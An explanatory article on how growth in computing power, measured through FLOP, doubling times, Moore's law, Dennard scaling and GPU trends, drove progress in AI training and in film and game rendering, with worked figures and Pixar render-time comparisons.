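# How growth in computing power has driven progress in graphics, simulation and machine learning

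## What compute and doubling times measure

Computer graphics, scientific simulation and machine learning all depend on very large amounts of arithmetic. "Compute" usually means the number of single operations a machine does or could do. For most of a century, the compute available for a given sum of money has doubled every few years. Since about 2010, the compute used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models has grown much faster. During training, a machine-learning program adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a body of data.

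According to the *Trends in AI* dashboard, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the AI chip performance that a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. The compute used to train the largest language models, the programs inside chatbots, doubles every 5.2 months. If both rates held for ten years, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much chip performance, and the largest training runs would use nearly ten million times as much compute. Cheaper chips alone therefore can't account for the growth of training runs.

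### Operations, speed and time

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. ("Floating-point" means that the computer stores each number as a string of digits plus an exponent that places the point.) Total computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster of chips is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Many papers write "FLOPs" for totals and "FLOPS" for speeds, which are easy to confuse.

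Most of this work now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Their arithmetic units multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which counts as two operations, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

A total is speed multiplied by time, and by the share of peak speed that the chip actually reaches:

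total FLOP = peak FLOP/s × seconds × share of peak achieved

Nvidia's H100 was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI lists its peak speed, for one widely used kind of calculation, as 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If an H100 achieves 40% of that, a share chosen only for this example, then in one day (86,400 seconds) it does 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 of them would need about 29 days.

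The share of peak matters because the speeds in most datasets come from manufacturers' specifications, which real programs seldom match. One cause is that the arithmetic units sit idle when numbers arrive too slowly from the memory chips beside them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which Nvidia's datacenter GPUs can move data to and from that memory has doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, far more slowly than their arithmetic speed. Software and the network between chips also slow programs down.

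Peak speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Epoch AI notes that formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and more work to process, and AI developers have moved to shorter ones over time. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The H100's 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores, which are special units that multiply blocks of numbers at once. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same chip peaks at 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about one fifteenth as much.

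### From yearly growth to doubling time

If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it has grown by gᵗ after t years. Setting gᵗ equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For g = 1.49, the formula gives a doubling time of 8.32 / 0.399, or 20.9 months. The table shows the doubling time for that rate and for two others from Epoch AI. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.70 orders of magnitude a year means a tenfold rise about every 17 months.

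| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 20.9 months (1.7 years) | 54× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 9,500× |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 9.8 million× |

The last column compounds each listed rate over ten years, though none of the three series has yet grown at its listed rate for that long. The column is still useful because it shows how much a modest error in a growth rate matters over time. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year for growth in chip performance per dollar. After three years, the results of those two rates differ by less than a factor of two. After ten years, the low rate compounds to about 22× and the high rate to about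 159×.

### Four quantities that people confuse

"Computing power" can mean the speed of one chip, the speed that a dollar buys, the capacity of all the chips in the world, or the compute used in a single training run.

A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s. Price-performance is that speed divided by the chip's inflation-adjusted price. The two can grow at very different rates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast, so a fixed budget buys about 37 times as much computing speed.

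World capacity is the combined computing power of all chips, so it rises when manufacturers make more chips, even if the chips stay the same. Because chips differ, the total is usually given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates built from company accounts and press reports, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached about 1.5 million by November.

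Like all peak speeds, the H100-equivalent is an imperfect measure of useful output, which can evidently grow much faster than operations per second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that in one recent year, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Unlike the other three measures, training compute is a total in FLOP, not a speed. A company can raise it without better chips by buying more chips or training for longer. The figure normally covers only the final run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only that run because papers often leave out the trial runs that developers use to choose a model's settings. The figure therefore understates the compute used to develop a model, by an amount that outsiders mostly can't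 see.

### Logarithmic charts and the lines through them

A quantity that grows fivefold a year looks almost flat on an ordinary chart until it rises sharply at the right-hand edge. Researchers therefore plot such quantities on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same amount, usually ten. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

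To find the slope, Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that a quantity Y follows Y = αe^(βt), where t is time in years and α and β are constants. Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln α + βt, a straight line with slope β. They then choose the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data points. The yearly growth factor is e^β and the doubling time is ln 2 / β, which is the earlier formula in years.

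A growth rate fitted to every data point can differ from one calculated from only the first and last. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rose about two and a half times between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Growth calculated from those two quarters alone is about 40% a year, while a line fitted to all twelve quarters gives 49%.

Errors in the data also matter less on a logarithmic scale. Many estimates of training compute could easily be off by a factor of two, but that moves a point by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude on charts that span eight or more. Sevilla and colleagues tested this by resampling their data 1,000 times and multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two. For 98 notable models from 2010 to 2022, they found a doubling time of 5.6 months, with 95% of the resampled results between 5.0 and 6.2 months.

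A separate measure, R², shows how closely the points follow the line by giving the share of the variation in the logged data that the line accounts for. It was 0.70 for those 98 models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a line to 47 frontier models, those among the largest of their time, and gets nearly the same doubling time, 5.3 months, with an R² of 0.98. Selecting only the largest models removes most of the scatter beforehand, so a tighter fit is to be expected.

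### Why published doubling times disagree

A measured doubling time can depend heavily on the start date. Chip performance per dollar grew 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, a doubling time of about 12 years. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 1.7-year figure averages these two periods and does not describe either one well. The growth rate of world capacity also shifted. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that.

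The estimated doubling time for training compute depends on both the start date and the systems included. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI examined 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Three years later, Lyzhov added seven newer models to their data and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

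Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 systems and explained the conflicting estimates by separating the models into two groups. Training compute for ordinary notable models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. From late 2015, a few corporations also built much larger models, which at first used about 100 times as much compute as the rest, and whose compute doubled about every 10 months. A single trend line that starts among the ordinary models and ends at the larger ones is too steep, and one that starts at AlphaGo Zero is too flat. The explanation is persuasive, but the group of larger models had only 16 members. The researchers picked them out by eye, then found a statistical threshold that matched, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

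Growth rates estimated from small samples can be misleading. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to twelve chosen models, from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to the estimated frontier runs of 2026, and finds growth of 3.5× a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months. The first and last models alone imply about 4.8× a year, so the result depends heavily on which ten models are chosen in between. Larger samples give steadier estimates. Epoch AI compared notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies, and all four selections gave a recent trend of 4× to 5× a year, or a doubling every 5.2 to 6 months. For training compute, that range is more reliable than any single figure.

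The number format matters most for the speed of chips. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the speed of 47 chips doubled every 2.3 years within a fixed format, and the switch from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores brought a further tenfold gain. That gain equalled more than seven years of progress at the fixed-format pace. Del Sozzo and colleagues get a doubling time of 1.43 years for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs alone. Their single 16-bit series includes tensor cores and uses 32-bit speeds for the years before Nvidia's chips had 16-bit hardware. Both results are sound, and the faster one suits a buyer of AI chips who made the switch.

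"Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of Nvidia's chips, is harder to defend because it combines 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit speeds as if they measured the same thing. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and it can't continue indefinitely because the number of bits can only be cut so far. One remedy, which Epoch AI uses for its price-performance series, is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no gain.

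Successive chips have improved more slowly for many people who simulate physical systems than for people who train models, because much scientific computing requires high-precision, 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found doubling times of between 2.05 and 3.79 years for 64-bit arithmetic, and the fastest chips have recently become slower at it as Nvidia has given priority to AI.

Images, simulations and AI models all improved as these quantities grew. This correlation is weak evidence of cause, because any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will track each other on a logarithmic chart. The improvements might have come from faster chips, larger budgets that bought more chips, or better algorithms that got more out of the same amount of computation, and the correlation alone doesn't show which of these was responsible or how.

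## How chips became faster and cheaper

The cost of computation was already falling quickly before the first microchip. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), compared the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of speed was roughly that of a clerk who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, halving every 3.7 years on average.

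Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Until then, even the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to 1944, though neighboring years fit almost as well. The cost then halved about every 1.9 years until 1980, and about every 1.1 years after that.

Nordhaus measured performance differently across the series, using addition times for the oldest machines, formulas that combine speed and memory for the early computers, and standard test programs for the recent ones. These measures are only loosely linked. Two test suites run on the same 30 personal computers, for example, gave growth rates of 24% and 38% a year. But the fall is so long that even a tenfold error in the total would change the average halving time by only about four months.

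### What Moore's law says

Moore's law comes from Gordon Moore's predictions about the number of components on a chip. People often quote it as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months, but Moore was not predicting speed, and the periods he gave were not 18 months.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. Past a certain number, so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number that made each component cheapest was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled each year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

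Ten years later, when Moore was at Intel, the most complex chips had kept close to that pace. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. Little waste was left to remove, so Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

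According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributed the 18-month doubling time to Dave House, an Intel colleague, who started from the two-year doubling of transistor counts and allowed for transistors also getting faster. Nordhaus, however, gives 18 months as Moore's own forecast.

### Why smaller transistors were faster

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. A voltage on its gate, a small electrode on top of a thin insulating layer, turns on a current in the channel underneath. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of this switch by a factor k and lower its voltages by the same factor. (They also have to raise the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by k.) Voltage and distance fall together, so the electric field inside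 the transistor stays the same. The charge moves as fast as before, over a shorter distance. The rest is arithmetic:

- Area is length times width. It falls to 1/k², so k² times as many transistors fit on the same silicon.
- Current falls to 1/k, because the channel is k times narrower and carries the same current per unit of width.
- Capacitance, the charge that the gate holds per volt, depends on area divided by the thickness of the insulator. It falls to (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
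- Switching time is capacitance × voltage ÷ current. It falls to (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, so the transistor switches k times as fast.
- Power per transistor is voltage × current, which falls to 1/k × 1/k = 1/k².
- Power per unit area is 1/k² for each transistor times k² as many transistors, which is 1. The chip runs no hotter than before.

If k is 1.4, a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and uses the same power, so it does 2.8 times as much switching per unit of energy. To test the theory, Dennard and colleagues built transistors with k = 5 and found that, after rescaling the voltages and currents, their electrical behavior matched that of the large ones.

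If engineers had shrunk transistors by this factor every two years, the computation done per unit of energy would have doubled about every 16 months. The observed doubling time was close to that, at about 18 months, according to the encyclopedia article *Dennard scaling*. This trend is called Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey.

### Why the speed gains ended around 2005

The 1974 paper also listed things that do not improve as chips shrink. A thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of its lower capacitance, so signals take just as long to travel along it. Leakage was a more serious problem. A transistor still lets a little current through below the threshold voltage at which it turns on, and this current grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold. The rate of that growth depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change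 it. Figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) imply that leakage grows about tenfold for every 80 millivolts taken off the threshold.

Chip makers had never followed Dennard's rules exactly. Horowitz and colleagues show that microprocessors ran at 5 volts from the early 1980s until the mid-1990s, while their features shrank from 2 micrometers to 0.5. Voltages then fell roughly in line with feature size until the 130-nanometer generation of the early 2000s. Designers also roughly doubled the clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes each second, with each generation, faster than the transistors were improving. Power per unit area rose 30-fold while voltages were falling.

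By then leakage was using a substantial part of the power budget, so threshold voltages could not be lowered further. The supply voltage stopped falling too, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply is close to its threshold. Switching power is capacitance × voltage² × frequency. If the voltage stays fixed while a transistor shrinks by a factor of k and runs k times as fast, its power stays the same. With k² as many transistors in the same area, the heat from each square millimeter rises by a factor of k², or about double per generation. Even at an unchanged frequency, it rises by a factor of k.

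Processor frequencies stopped rising mainly because of the power that higher frequencies needed, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Intel dropped its single-core development in May 2004, as *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) recounts, and turned to chips with several processors, or cores.

Processor performance has grown more slowly since the 1990s, though estimates of the slowdown vary. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) uses results from SPEC, a standard set of test programs. Scores grew 26% a year on the 1992 and 1995 versions, about 14% on the next two, and 10.5% on the 2017 version. Other sources describe a much faster peak. The computer architect David Patterson, in a 2018 talk abstract published by O'Reilly, wrote that performance had once doubled every 18 months, or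 59% a year, and had risen only 3% in the latest year. The estimates probably differ partly because some series follow only the fastest chip of each year. The slowdown is large on any of these figures. At 59% a year, a processor becomes about 100 times as fast in a decade, compared with 2.7 times at 10.5%.

### Parallel, specialized and less precise

Chip makers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer make each one much faster without using more power. Most of the gains since then have come from three changes in how chips use their transistors.

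Chip designers divided the work among many processors. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this saves power because two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and slower units can run at a lower voltage. As an illustration, if half speed allowed a 20% lower voltage, the pair would use 0.8², or 64%, of the power of the single unit.

This works only for tasks that split into independent parts. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share s of a program must run in sequence, n processors speed it up by

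speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5% of a program must run serially, no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times as fast. Hennessy (2020) blames this limit for the end of the "easy" multicore era. Graphics and the matrix arithmetic in neural networks largely avoid it because they can be split into many separate calculations, such as those for the millions of pixels in an image. GPUs suit both because each group of cores carries out one instruction on many pieces of data at once. An H100 GPU has up to 16,896 CUDA cores.

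Designers also built circuits for a single kind of operation. The first tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers and added a third in one clock cycle. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, while an ordinary core does one of each per cycle. Specialized circuits avoid the overhead that a general-purpose unit needs for flexibility, but they are of little use for other operations.

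The third change was the move to shorter number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the circuits for these formats also take up less of the chip.

In 2024 Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from the P100 of 2016 to the B200. The table breaks this gain into steps, with the H100 as a midpoint, to estimate the size of each contribution. It uses the P100 and B200 speeds that Del Sozzo and colleagues quote, their rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, and the H100 speeds given earlier.

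| Chip and type of calculation | Trillion operations per second | Gain over previous row | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 16-bit, ordinary cores | 19 | | |
| H100, 16-bit, ordinary cores | 134 | 7.1× | More cores, and a faster clock |
| H100, 16-bit, tensor cores | 990 | 7.4× | Specialized circuits |
| B200, 16-bit, tensor cores | 2,500 | 2.5× | Mostly two chips joined in one package |
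| B200, 4-bit, tensor cores | 10,000 | 4× | Shorter number format |
| B200, 4-bit, half the numbers zero | 20,000 | 2× | Skipped multiplications by zero |

Parallel hardware thus accounts for a factor of about 18, specialized circuits for about 7, and shorter formats for 4. The last factor of 2 comes from sparsity, which helps only when at least two of every four numbers are zero. The split is approximate because Nvidia has published less about the B200's design than about its older chips, and some of the 2.5-fold step may come from better tensor cores. The P100 had already gained from the move to 16 bits, so shorter formats would contribute a factor of 8 if counted from 32-bit arithmetic.

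Few programs get the full thousandfold gain. A program that needs 16-bit numbers and has few zeros in its data gets about 130-fold, and one that can't use tensor cores gets far less.

### How fast GPUs are improving now

The study by Del Sozzo and colleagues covers 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Speed has grown fastest in 16-bit arithmetic, and in every case speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed.

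| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 40.8% |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 31.3% |
| 64-bit speed, chips with few 64-bit units | 20.1% | 3.79 years | 4.9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 7.8% |

The rates per dollar are lower because chip prices have risen. Launch prices doubled about every five years across the whole range, and every 3.4 years for the fastest GPU of each year. The prices are the weakest part of the data because Nvidia typically announces no official price for its top datacenter GPUs, and the researchers had to leave about a third of the chips out of the price analysis.

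Power has risen too, from 171 watts for the fastest GPU of 2007 to 1,100 watts for the fastest of 2025. Even so, the fastest GPUs' 16-bit speed per watt grew 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. That is close to the 18 months Koomey found, but the causes have changed. Under Dennard scaling, the same calculation took less energy whenever transistors shrank. Much of the recent gain depends on tensor cores and 16-bit numbers, so software that can use neither has gained much less. Memory bandwidth per watt doubled only every 3.9 years.

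Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. The estimate covers all the main makers and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%, fairly close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 40.8%, which is also unadjusted.

Epoch AI's data also show why performance per dollar grew in spurts. A chip's speed is fixed once it goes on sale, and its price falls slowly. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the price of the H100 line fell from about $30,000 to $26,000, and its performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by only a quarter. The GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. The average therefore jumps when buyers switch generations. Blackwell chips rose from none of the spending in the third quarter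 of 2024 to 79% in the last quarter of 2025. The average performance per dollar of chips purchased rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025.

Some of the measured difference in price-performance between chips reflects profit margins. Google's TPU v6e appears to give 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes a large margin. If Nvidia cut its margin, the measured price-performance of its chips would rise without any advance in engineering.

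### Whether Moore's law is dead

The claim is close to right about the speed of a single processor. Dennard scaling has ended, and the old growth rates have not returned in the two decades since. The claim is also partly right about the economics that Moore described in 1965. His curve depended on components that kept getting cheaper, and Hennessy's slides show that the cost per transistor is now falling more slowly. Growth in transistors per chip has also "slowed down a lot", according to Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025).

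Chip growth, one of Moore's three factors from 1975, has also nearly reached its limit. The largest GPUs are now about as big as chip-printing equipment can make in one piece. Nvidia has responded by joining separate pieces of silicon in one package, which adds transistors but doesn't shrink them or necessarily make them much cheaper.

Chips are still gaining transistors, and computation is still getting cheaper. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) takes new types of chip and cloud computing into account and finds that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly. The decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, about a decade after improvement in single processors slowed. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs has doubled in less than two years, the period Moore gave for the doubling of components on a chip. That pace applies to work that can be split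 among thousands of cores and done with low-precision numbers. A program that must run its steps in order still depends on the speed of a single processor, which now improves by about 10% a year.

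## How more computing power produces better images

A computer-generated image is a grid of pixels, often several million, and rendering is the process of computing a color for each one. The two main rendering methods differ greatly in how much computation they need.

### Two ways to draw a scene

Rasterization starts from the objects in the scene, whose surfaces are usually meshes of triangles. For each triangle, the renderer

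1. projects the three corners onto the screen, dividing their horizontal and vertical positions by their distance from the camera so that distant objects come out smaller,
2. finds the pixels that the triangle covers,
3. checks at each pixel whether anything drawn earlier is nearer to the camera, and
4. if nothing is, computes a color from the material and the lights.

The renderer can process each triangle and then discard it, which makes the method fast and keeps memory use low. But a triangle's color then can't easily depend on the rest of the scene, so shadows and reflections need workarounds. To find shadows, for example, the renderer can first draw the scene from the lamp's position. Any surface missing from that view is in shadow.

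Ray tracing follows light backward, from the viewer into the scene, because few of the rays that leave a lamp reach the viewer and following them all would waste most of the computation. In *An Improved Illumination Model for Shaded Display*, Whitted (1980) sent a ray from the viewer through each pixel to the first surface it hit. From that point, the program sent new rays toward each lamp to test for shadow, and others in the directions of reflection and refraction. The reflected and refracted rays could hit other surfaces and branch again.

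Whitted's method reproduced mirrors and glass, but not the soft light that matte surfaces scatter onto each other. James Kajiya's path tracing, from 1986, reproduces this light by continuing each path in a random direction whenever it hits a surface. The average over many paths approaches the correct color. According to the textbook *Physically Based Rendering*, Kajiya's 256 × 256 pixel picture of two spheres took seven hours on an IBM computer that had cost about $280,000.

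### What an image costs

The work in path tracing is roughly

rays = pixels × samples per pixel × bounces per path × frames

where each sample is one path. Christensen, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *RenderMan XPU*, describe the newest version of Pixar's renderer and show a test image of 1,024 × 554 pixels with 1,024 samples per pixel. That comes to 581 million paths. If each path has five bounces, a number chosen only for this example, the image needs 2.9 billion rays, plus more to test for shadows. Disney's *Zootopia 2* (2025) has 144,355 frames, according to Disney Animation's *Filmmaking Process*, and twice as many in 3D. A film of that length at the settings of Pixar's test image would need about 420 trillion rays.

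Doubling the pixels, bounces or frames doubles the cost and gives twice as many of them. Extra samples bring diminishing returns. If the brightness of single paths varies with standard deviation σ, and the paths are independent, the average of n paths has variance σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of that:

error = σ / √n

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. Doubling the computing power reduces the noise by only 29%.

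### Film and game budgets

A game that runs at 60 frames a second must draw each frame in 16.7 milliseconds. Seymour (2018) reported on the RenderMan website that each frame in the most complex shots of Pixar's *Coco* (2017) took 50 hours to render, which is 10.8 million times as long, or 23.4 doublings.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 50 hours are for a single processor core. Fifty cores would finish the frame in an hour, and a game can use a whole GPU. If one GPU did the rendering work of 500 cores (a round number for illustration), GPU speed would still have to double about 14 times. At Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate of one doubling every 1.67 years for 32-bit speed, and without better algorithms, games could draw frames like *Coco*'s in real time about 24 years after the film came out.

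### How studios and game developers used the extra power

The table compares reported render times over four decades. For the later films, each time is the total for all the processors that worked on a frame, so the artists waited less time than the table shows.

| Work | Method | Processor time per frame | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitted's still images, 1980 | Ray tracing | 44 to 122 minutes | One VAX-11/780 |
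| *Luxo Jr.*, 1986 | Reyes | 1.5 hours | CCI 6/32, 4 to 6 times as fast as the VAX |
| *Toy Story*, 1995 | Reyes | About 7 hours on average | About 300 processors |
| *Coco*, 2017 | Path tracing | 50 hours for complex shots, sometimes 150 | About 50,000 cores |
| *Elemental*, 2023 | Path tracing | Not reported | More than 150,000 cores |

Cook, Carpenter and Catmull designed Reyes, Pixar's early rendering system, to render a two-hour film in a year, which allows about three minutes a frame (*The Reyes Image Rendering Architecture*, 1987). Reyes cut every surface into "micropolygons" about half a pixel wide and colored them one object at a time. It replaced most reflected rays with stored pictures of the surroundings.

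Filmmakers in the 1980s avoided ray tracing mainly because of memory. A reflected ray can hit any object, so the renderer needs quick access to the whole scene, and few interesting scenes fit in the memory of the time. *Physically Based Rendering* treats this as a bigger obstacle than the shortage of arithmetic. More FLOP/s alone would not have put path tracing into films in the 1980s. Memory has continued to matter. Pixar's Dylan Sisson told VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026) that GPUs from ten years earlier could not hold a production frame, while Nvidia's Blackwell can hold 99% of Pixar's shots.

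Reyes missed its three-minute target by a wide margin. A frame of the short film *Luxo Jr.* had almost the same number of pixels as one of Whitted's images but needed between 3 and 12 times as much calculation. It would have taken between six and nine hours on Whitted's VAX, but the new machine was several times faster.

Sources differ on how long each frame of *Toy Story* took. SFO Museum's *Toy Story at Twenty* gives 3 to 24 hours, and TechRadar's *25 years of magic* gives up to 30. The average in the table comes from production figures published at the time, which give 800,000 computer-hours for about 114,000 frames. The hardware is better documented. /Film's *Elemental Required The Most Computer Power Pixar Has Ever Used* reports 294 cores for *Toy Story*, 923 for *Finding Nemo* (2003) and over 150,000 for *Elemental*. *The Making of Toy Story*, by Henne, Hickel and colleagues at Pixar,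 reports "over 300 processors" from Sun Microsystems, plus some Silicon Graphics machines. The figure for *Coco* is from AIwire (2018), which adds that Pixar had to borrow computers from Lucasfilm and Disney.

Pixar used about 500 times as many cores to render *Elemental* as it did for *Toy Story*. Each core was also very roughly 50 times as fast, if the SPEC growth rates from Shape of Code are a fair guide. With the *Elemental* hardware, Pixar could have rendered all of *Toy Story* in well under an hour.

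Early graphics cards applied a fixed set of lighting formulas. From about 2001, game developers could write their own small programs, called shaders, to run for every corner of a triangle and every pixel. Jon Peddie Research finds that the number of shader processors on a GPU doubled about every two years for 25 years, a few thousandfold increase. Resolution and frame rate rose more slowly. Going from 1,024 × 768 pixels at 60 frames a second to 3,840 × 2,160 at 120 requires 21 times as many pixels per second. Most of the added power could therefore go into more work on each pixel, such as finer shadows and more realistic skin.

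### Blinn's law

The graphics researcher Jim Blinn observed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant." A studio has to deliver a fixed number of frames by a fixed date. If its computers get faster, its artists can finish early, but they nearly always make the frames more elaborate instead.

The extra detail is visible in recent films. The main characters of *Elemental* are made of fire and water, and each had about 10,000 animation controls instead of Pixar's usual 4,000, according to /Film. Pixar's *Toy Story 5* (2026) was the first feature to use the much faster RenderMan XPU. In some scenes, 50 Buzz Lightyears ride 50 toy horses, and VFX Voice reports that the first shots with all 100 characters crashed the software and the computers.

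Taken literally, the law understates the growth in computation. Total processor time has risen, while the time people are prepared to wait has stayed roughly constant. Disney's *Tangled* (2010) took 11.5 million hours to render, and *Big Hero 6* (2014) took far more, on 55,000 cores, according to Computer Graphics World.

Some speedups do shorten the wait. *The Workflow Scale* (Enderton and Wexler, 2011) argues that modest speedups don't, as Blinn's law predicts, but that a large enough one changes how an artist works. RenderMan XPU seems to provide such a speedup. Christensen and colleagues report that many changes to the materials of complex objects used to take tens of seconds to appear and now take milliseconds, so an artist can drag a slider and watch the result.

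Some of the added computation also saved labor without necessarily improving the picture. On *Toy Story*, lighting artists could place shadows separately from the lamps that cast them and alter reflections by hand. Path tracing produces soft shadows and reflected light automatically, and it has essentially one quality setting, the number of samples per pixel. A Pixar employee quoted in Fortune (2015) describes a "huge efficiency" gain from software that automatically cast the glow of Joy, a character in *Inside Out*, onto her surroundings.

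### What better algorithms contributed

Better algorithms contributed to the improvement along with computing power. In Whitted's program, finding the surfaces that rays hit took 75% of the time for simple scenes and over 95% for complex ones. Whitted enclosed each object in a sphere, so the program could skip the object if a ray missed its sphere. Later renderers nest such volumes in a tree. For a scene with a million triangles, a well-built tree can reduce the tests per ray from a million to a few dozen.

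Other algorithms reduce σ, the variation between samples. Halving σ saves as much time as a chip four times as fast. Suppose f(x) is the light that reaches a point from direction x, and the renderer picks directions with probability density p(x). The average of f(x)/p(x) gives the right total as long as p is above zero wherever f is, but the noise depends heavily on p. If p were proportional to f, every sample would give the same value and one would be enough. Since f isn't known in advance, the renderer uses an approximation, sending more rays toward bright lamps or in directions that the material reflects strongly. Eric Veach's work of 1997 included a way to combine several such approximations.

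Techniques for saving samples are still producing gains. *Zootopia 2* was the first film to use the second generation of Disney Animation's "path guiding", a technique that learns during rendering where the light comes from. Whitted saved samples differently, by adding them only where neighboring values differed sharply. He did this to cut render times, according to *J Turner Whitted explains how he stumbled into global illumination* (Roberts, 2018).

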